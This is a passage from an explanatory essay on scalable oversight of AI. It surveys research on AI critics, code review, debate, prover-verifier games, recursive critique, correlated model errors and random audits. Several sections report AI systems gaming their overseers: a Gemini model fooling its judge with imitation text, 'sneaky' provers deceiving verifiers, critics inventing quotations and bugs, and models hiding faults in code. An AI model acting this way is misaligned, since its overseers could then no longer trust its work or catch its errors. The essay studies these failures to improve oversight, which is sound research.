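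The critics were essentially right that the compounds were not new to science. The software did better at identifying compounds than the harshest criticism suggested, since the re-analysis upheld 36 of its 40 identifications (90%). But the people who did the re-analysis had built the laboratory, and they used the same diffraction patterns. A more careful look at the same peaks won't persuade someone who doubts that diffraction can tell two arrangements of atoms apart. They would want a different kind of measurement, such as one that shows which elements sit where in the crystal.

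Google's researchers had the same problem more recently, when they connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. According to a summary of Schmidgall and colleagues' *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, the reactor produced a layered material that resembles the intended one in important ways, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed.

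## Do AI critics help people judge work they cannot check alone?

Until somebody measures the atomic structure of that material, a chemist can judge the result only by reading the report. People who read long arguments or unfamiliar code are often in the same position, and researchers have built AI *critics* to help them. A critic looks for flaws in a piece of work and describes them in words. A person then reads the work and the critique and decides what to believe.

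AI critics should help when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, such as a sign error in a proof. But some of the flaws they report are as hard to check as the work itself, and critics can also report flaws that don't exist.

Most AI critics are language models with extra training. The model receives a task and an attempt at it, then lists problems, often linking each one to the relevant passage. Developers can train it to imitate critiques that people wrote, or to produce more critiques like those of its own that people rate highly.

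### Hidden flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used the imitation method at OpenAI. Their models criticised short summaries that answered a question about a text. In one example from their data, the text is a story about a quiet king who does everything himself, and the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, as the story's last words make clear.

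Paid workers then looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The workers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the workers without critiques.

A worker shown eight critiques may accept some that are wrong, which would raise the number of flaws reported without improving anyone's judgment. Saunders and colleagues could test for this because they had asked people to write some misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Workers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The summary writers also judged whether the workers' other complaints were valid. They accepted 71% of those from workers with critiques and 73% from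 workers without, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest.

This is good evidence that critiques help people notice flaws. It is weaker evidence that they help with work people can't check alone, because the workers could have checked these summaries by reading the text carefully, which took around ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues concede that the task wasn't very hard and the result might not carry over to harder ones.

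### Recognising a flaw without describing it

A model that can tell a summary is bad but can't say why isn't much use as a critic. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's abilities to produce good work, to recognise flawed work and to describe the flaws. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the summaries that each ability would deliver:

- *Produce:* the model writes a summary, and that is the result.
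- *Recognise:* the model writes two summaries, and the result is the one that it rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Describe:* the model writes two summaries and criticises both. People judge how serious and valid the critiques are, and the result is the summary that comes off better.

If the model could put every flaw it recognised into words, describing flaws should work about as well as recognising them. On summaries, describing worked less well, and larger models didn't close the gap. The same happened on a type of logic puzzle, but describing worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

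Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. Some of that knowledge may not help a reader. For example, a model might detect a writing style that is common in poor summaries without finding a fault in the summary it is critiquing. Even so, a critique that mentions only small faults doesn't show that the model detected no large ones.

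### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code rather than summaries. They built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT.

Most of the critic's training data came from bugs that contractors inserted on purpose. They took code from ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, the original function makes several separate lists. The altered function makes a single list and refers to it several times, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. The contractors also ran an existing critic on each bug and tried to choose bugs that it missed at least one time in three.

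The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they mentioned the inserted bug. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human reviewers who had a median of five years' experience in Python and took around 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on those bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute CriticGPT's advantage mainly to the brevity of the human reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could surely beat the model.

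However, CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. It did so less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high".

In another part of the study, reviewers started with a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those by people alone, but no more thorough than those by CriticGPT alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

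The evidence that people removed mistakes is a little weaker than it looks. Raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug, because they had a description of it. They agreed much less on the other questions, such as whether a critique contained an invented problem. If a reviewer mistakes an invented bug for a real one, the rater could make the same mistake.

### Finding more and inventing more

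A critic that makes more claims will usually catch more bugs but also make more false claims. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques of each program, and a formula selected the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus size would help people most.

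OpenAI later gave a rule for choosing in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that reviews the company's own code. The rule weighs the loss a correct comment would prevent against the effort of checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm, given how likely the comment is to be correct.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. If checking takes 50 minutes, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A critic therefore needs to be much more precise when its comments are hard for people to check than when they are quick to check, unless the flaws it finds are also much more serious.

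### When tests decided who was right

The reviews in the CriticGPT study measured how many flaws people reported. McAleese and colleagues tested separately whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. They used hard problems like those in programming contests, where a suite of tests decides whether a solution is correct. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Seeing critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to how often they picked correctly.

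This experiment comes closest to testing whether critics help with work people can't check, since the contractors struggled with the harder problems and the answer didn't depend on anybody's opinion. It used an early critic that wrote one critique per solution. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution at all, and they suspect that a critic with so much less computation couldn't find the bugs. The result shows that a critic can fail where people need it, but critics have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't show that today's critics would fail.

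### Why researchers plant flaws

The strongest results from both OpenAI studies depend on flaws that somebody planted or had already found. The researchers had good reasons to use known flaws. Many pieces of work contain no serious flaw, and raters may be unable to tell when a critic has missed one or whether an obscure complaint is true. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, probably because the raters disagreed so often.

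But a person who plants a flaw must understand it, so these experiments can't include flaws that no person could understand. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. One version of CriticGPT learned to ignore many kinds of error that the contractors had rarely inserted. The natural bugs in the study avoid that problem, but the researchers knew about them only because a person had already caught them.

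When nobody knows the answer, a critique that changes a person's mind is hard to interpret. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

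The critic may have found real problems that the first person missed. It may also have persuaded some people of problems that weren't there. The researchers could have checked which explanation was right if they had planted a flaw. The two groups of answers also weren't quite comparable, since only one consisted of answers the critic had objected to.

### Errors that experts have marked

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy with five datasets of long answers in which experts have marked the errors. For science questions, GPT-4 drafted deliberately flawed solutions, and experts, mostly with PhDs, rewrote many of them to make the flaws harder to spot. For medical questions, GPT-4 tried to answer correctly, and clinicians explained what it got wrong. Other experts checked arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, sentence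 by sentence.

The collection separates noticing that an answer is wrong from naming the error. Human experts who took the same tests were often much better at the first:

| Material | Experts' verdicts that were right | Errors that experts named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Law | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgery (three clinicians voting) | 91.1% | 84.6% |
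| Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The medical result is a good example of the oversight problem because the clinician accepted more than half of the flawed answers. Recchia and colleagues had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so the answers were unusually misleading, but they had set aside 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians agreed with the official answer. Partway through the original marking, they told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often. The group who served as second clinician showed no such change.

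The models, from late 2024 and early 2025, are now well out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally did best. Nearly all the models beat the clinician on the medical answers, but none came close to the human expert in Lojban. GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling whether a science solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the error. A reader who trusted its critiques would often have rejected a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and might then have changed a correct step.

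People also have trouble spotting bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion. Annotators found faults in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict about a piece of code. When other experts had to say what was wrong with such arguments, their explanations matched the reference only 26.4% of the time. Some mismatches may come from ambiguity in the task, since the experts often disagreed with each other. But the low score suggests that people don't examine the reasoning closely once a conclusion looks right.

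### Code review at OpenAI

By late 2025 OpenAI had moved AI code review from experiments to daily use. An AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's code and comments on some of them. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They chose to let it miss some problems so that more of its comments would be correct, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

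When the reviewer comments, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. This is a useful measure of whether developers find the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure precision, because an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. OpenAI also reports that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes later. That would be better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the author's opinion of the comment, but the company gives no figures.

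Developers elsewhere have been less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, since an author can respond to a comment without adopting the suggested code. Still, the gap is large enough that OpenAI's rate may not be typical.

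Even experts found the comments hard to judge. Maja Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and the newer reviewer, said in a talk (Trębacz, 2025) that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate comments, but they struggled to tell whether a comment was right when the code wasn't theirs. She had the same trouble with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong, and only after an hour of digging found that the AI was right "and I was the fool". A busier developer would have wrongly dismissed those comments.

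OpenAI's test of how many bugs the reviewer catches includes only issues that people had already identified. A more recent benchmark, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It uses 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

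The original human reviewers had missed some of those bugs, which surfaced only after the project had accepted the change. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of these, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught in time. This is strong evidence that AI critics can find flaws that human reviewers missed, although users or developers did eventually notice them. The AI reviewers did considerably worse on a company's private code, where bugs more often depended on something outside the change. They also sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code.

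### When the critique is wrong

An AI critic that is right 70% of the time helps people only if they can tell when it is wrong, and several experiments suggest that they often can't.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs containing planted problems. Some started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT. The second group kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the places it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than the developers who worked alone, but no greater number of serious ones, and saved no time. Even a review with no false statements could lead developers to miss a serious bug by drawing their attention to other parts of the program.

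Doing their own research doesn't reliably help people judge a model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right. Participants read its answers and then looked for evidence online, some with the model's advice on how to check its claims. Both those who had the advice and those who didn't became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect the model to be right may find support for almost anything it says.

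The same study also casts doubt on some earlier positive results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that the participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't involve detecting the model's mistakes, and its benefit shrinks as models come to know everything the participants know.

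In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The participants were mostly adopting good suggestions, not catching bad ones.

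People can also distrust AI for bad reasons. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 students and professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that a language model had written the fix they preferred, they tended to switch to the human one, regardless of which was technically better. So a warning label on AI work could reduce over-reliance without making people's judgments more accurate.

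### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

What people see of an AI's work affects how well they judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check individual sentences from an AI system's answers for factual errors. An AI assistant also researched each sentence, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The main comparison used the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. It was right on only about 60% of these, and people working alone did better.

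People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. These effects roughly cancelled out, so seeing all three gave no significant overall benefit.

Another group saw only the search results and the passages the assistant had quoted from them. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. People working alone were 61.5% accurate when the verdict was wrong, so the evidence did no harm in those cases, though the small gain could be chance. Readers can check and weigh a quotation themselves instead of mostly having to trust a verdict.

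After more practice, people working alone had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The best kind of help therefore depends on how good the person already is, and a design that worked in one experiment may do harm a few months later.

Whether an AI critic helps also depends on whether the person can read its evidence. A person can easily compare a sentence with a quotation from a web page, but the evidence for a flaw in a large program may be the program itself. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI critiques of published papers, some of them based on the papers' code. One scientist thought a criticism seemed correct but couldn't be certain without going through all the code. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code, a second AI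 system.

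## Can one AI check another when people can check neither?

The scientist who asked Claude Code about a criticism was passing the check to a second AI system. That works if somebody can judge the second system's answer, but otherwise adding a third system leaves the same problem. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange AI systems so that a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, can correctly evaluate work it could not have done itself.

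### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two AI systems against each other. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The method was meant mainly for training, with each system learning to win. It assumes it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it.

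1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the author says.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library.

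The judge now only has to look up the version, which takes a minute and requires no understanding of the rest of the code.

The version number doesn't prove that the function is wrong, since the other version might return the same value. The judge infers that the function is wrong because its author knew the code, wanted to win and had no better reply. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who switches to a new argument loses. If both debaters are weak, or if they cooperate to mislead the judge, the verdict can be wrong even when the last step is true.

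Some disputes can be narrowed exactly to one claim that the judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. She has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, so Bob names a wrong one and she splits it the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

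Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. The debaters made rival claims and chose pixels to support them, but they could not fake a pixel, just as they could not fake the library version. When they chose six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Prover-verifier games

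In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and alternated between training the verifier and training the prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier practice at resisting deception.

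A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. As training in the game went on, the prover's helpful solutions became clearer and people judged them more accurately. People also became worse at judging its sneaky solutions, so the training made the prover better at deceiving them too.

The method assumes that whatever helps a small model check a solution will also help a person, which seems to have been true here. It also needs known answers to train on, and nobody has those for flaws that people can't confirm.

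### Judging a critique of a critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that each further level is easier still. At every level, the judge compares two pieces of work from the level below and answers the original question.

They tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, people working alone got 66.3% right. Those comparing two solutions got 82.5%, those comparing two critiques got 90.6%, and those comparing two critiques of critiques got 93.8%.

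Some of this gain comes from using more people. A judge who compares two critiques draws on about five people's work in all. In mathematics, a majority vote among five people working separately got 81.8%, and the method scored about nine percentage points higher. On puzzles about figures, the method got 79.7% and the vote got 78.1%, a difference of one question.

Wen and colleagues then chose questions on which AI models did better than the participants. In mathematics, participants scored 43.8% alone and 70.3% when comparing critiques by the model Qwen2.5-72B, whose critiques were right 61.7% of the time. On an English test, participants comparing its critiques scored 64.1%, slightly less than the 65.6% expected from copying one critique.

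However, the researchers had removed every question that the model always got wrong, and people most need help with those questions. A test without people suggests what might have happened if they had kept them. When the smaller Qwen2.5-14B compared two of its own answers, one right and one wrong, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time. These models are old, but any judge who sees two versions of the same mistake will have trouble noticing it.

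### How well judges do after a debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's answers to hard reading questions. It tested longer debates, in which the debaters could quote the text and the judge could ask questions. These worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the judges couldn't see the whole text, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant quotations.

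*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Before the debate, 41.3% of them chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Consultancy didn't help, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

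The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the final score isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the percentages correspond to only 38 and then 53 of 92 people. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

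*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged it. The judge saw the whole problem, and the researchers knew which solutions were correct. The critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

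In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. When the judge in one of the failed pairs worked without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

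Rebuttals also added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the theory, in which rebuttals are supposed to narrow the dispute. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, much as in the CriticGPT experiments.

Recchia and colleagues point out that research on these methods has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the real flaw.

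### Training models to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate for its original purpose. They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, with a reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The solutions didn't develop the imitation text, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a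 model trained directly on the correct answers.

But the critic also learned tricks. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

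The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see which restrictions worked. In a field without known answers, a judge that debaters had learned to fool could look just like one that was working well.

### As the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. The models then competed in four games, each with an overseer playing against at least one opponent.

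In the debate game, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The results were less encouraging in the game closest to a security audit, where one model hid a fault in a program and the overseer looked for it. General ability helped the hiding model much more than it helped the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot.

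If the gap is too wide for one step, a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, but every step has to succeed. If each of five independent steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game, at 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for hidden faults. Both estimates fell when the systems were stronger.

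These estimates come from curves fitted to simple games between models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds today. Still, the overseer had only about an even chance of success even in the game that favoured it most.

### When nobody can point to the mistake

Debate assumes that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can show where the error is. That isn't always possible, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers.

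Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob picks the range that includes 83, and the dispute soon narrows to whether 83 divides 8051, which it does.

Suppose Alice had made the same argument in August 2026 about RSA-896, the number that Weis factored a month later. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so Alice and Bob could both have known that her claim was false. But Bob wouldn't have known which range contained a factor, so he would have had to guess, and he would almost certainly have picked a range without one and lost.

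A large program could pose the same problem. A model might claim that the program is safe and support this with 1,000 smaller claims, one for each function. Programs of that size nearly always have bugs, so the reviewer may have good reason to think that at least one of the smaller claims is false but be unable to say which. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

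### Prover-estimator debate

Their reply is a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off he was in the direction she named. A person judges the question that remains in the last round.

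Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that they aren't all true. Alice must then find a mistake in his probabilities. If she picks a claim at random, it is probably true, and Bob was off by only 10 percentage points. If she tries the same trick in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

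Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computation than Alice uses, as long as she makes only a few claims per round. An honest Alice can also win, but only under two conditions:

- *Provability:* on nearly all questions, she can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up.
- *Stability:* small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion.

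The claim that a drug works can be stable. If two thirds of the studies find that it works, most of the evidence still favours the drug even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. The claim that all 1,000 functions in a program are safe is much more fragile. Someone who is 99.9% sure that each function is safe, with independent doubts about each, should still put the chance that at least one is faulty at 63%.

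A correct argument this fragile can lose, because the method can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, but it means the method helps least with claims that nothing is wrong, which are already the hardest to check.

The theorem concerns idealised players and assumes that the person's final judgment is right, so it doesn't show that real training would work. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. They are now among the paper's authors.

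### Models make the same mistakes

Agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than people often assume, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

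Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much this matters. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models check the same 1,000 false vulnerability reports and each accepts 10% of them, the first will accept 100. The table shows how much the second one helps.

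| Correlation between errors | False reports that both accept | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58% |

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 openly available models. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activity, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. For written answers, the average across all pairs was 0.25. A second model clearly helps in this example, but anyone who assumed independent errors would expect 10 shared mistakes and get at least 30.

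Choosing the second model from a different family helped little. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the models' activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The results depended on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation between the models. Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

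The experiments on panels give more reason to mix models. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of the same model discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, but did the opposite in the mixed panels.

People can also catch some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake. Someone could also ask models whether a function can overflow and, separately, whether it is safe from overflows. But a model that gets both answers wrong is still consistent, so passing this check doesn't prove that a model is right.

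### Where a person can still check

The false report about the repaired FreeBSD function claimed that a negative number could pass the new check. In a debate with a human judge, the other side would reply that the number can't be negative, and the judge could look up its type in the code. In prover-estimator debate, a person also answers the last question, but what that answer implies about the original claim depends on the theorem's conditions.

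Recursive critique ends with a person judging two critiques. That person might look up the number's type, but might also choose the more convincing critique without opening the code. A verifier model, an AI judge or a panel of models gives only a verdict, so anyone who relies on it is trusting the models. Microsoft's MDASH also has agents debate each candidate flaw, but it then tries to build a proof that a person can run.

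If developers use debate with human judges only for training, people may still have to take the system's answers on trust. Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can give its answer without holding a debate. They also suggest training a model to predict the human judges' decisions, because people's time is expensive. A maintainer who received a vulnerability report from such a system would have no debate to read and no narrow claim to check, unless somebody ran a debate on that report.

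## Does a good record on checkable findings justify trust in the rest?

That maintainer might believe the report anyway, because the system's last fifty reports turned out to be right. The maintainer would then be arguing from track record, inferring that the system is probably right about findings nobody can check because it was right about all the ones somebody could.

This reasoning is common and often works, but it requires that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones and that the system behave the same way on both. Suppose the fifty reports all concerned crashes, and the new one claims that a login procedure has a subtle design flaw. A record on crashes is weak evidence about design flaws, so the first condition is doubtful. The second would fail if the developers had rewarded the system for reporting crashes that really happened, but for answering design questions with explanations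 that people found convincing.

### How many random checks does it take?

An auditor can meet the first condition by choosing at random which findings to check. If a share p of all the findings are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen findings are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, this chance falls just below 5% when n reaches 59. An auditor who checks 59 random findings and finds no mistakes can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the findings are wrong.

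Ruling out an error rate of 1% in the same way takes 299 checks, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the right number. If one checked finding is wrong, the auditor needs a sample of 473 instead of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of findings, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Random selection also helps with the second condition. If the auditor draws the sample after the system has finished, the system can't have treated the chosen findings differently from the others.

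The formula doesn't work if somebody chose the cases for another reason. For example, the firms that reviewed Project Glasswing's findings started with those that appeared serious. The maintainers of curl received 45 unreviewed findings and accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities.

Even a proper random audit gives only an average error rate. At a rate of 1%, 30,000 findings would include 300 mistakes, which could all be of one rare kind. If one finding in 200 concerns encryption, for example, there is a 22% chance that 299 random checks include no encryption findings. An auditor who cares about encryption needs a separate sample of those findings.

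### When nobody can settle a case

These calculations assume that the auditor eventually learns the truth about every finding in the sample, even if checking is slow and expensive. An auditor might spend a week on each of 59 findings, which nobody could do for 30,000. Random audits are therefore very useful for claims that can be checked, but only with a lot of time or money.

Samples are much less useful for claims that nobody can settle. Suppose an auditor draws 300 findings, settles 180 of them and finds two mistakes. The error rate among the settled findings is about 1%. The error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 0.7%, if the other 120 findings are all right, to 41%, if they are all wrong. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range much, because about 40% of the findings would still be unsettled.

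The auditor might replace each case that can't be checked with one that is easier to check. The sample would then no longer be random, even though the result would look like a complete audit with a 1% error rate.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Researchers can test how a system behaves on uncheckable cases by pretending that some checkable cases are uncheckable. They train the system without the correct answers to those cases, then use the answers to grade it.

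Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an early version of this experiment at OpenAI, with a weak AI model standing in for the human supervisor:

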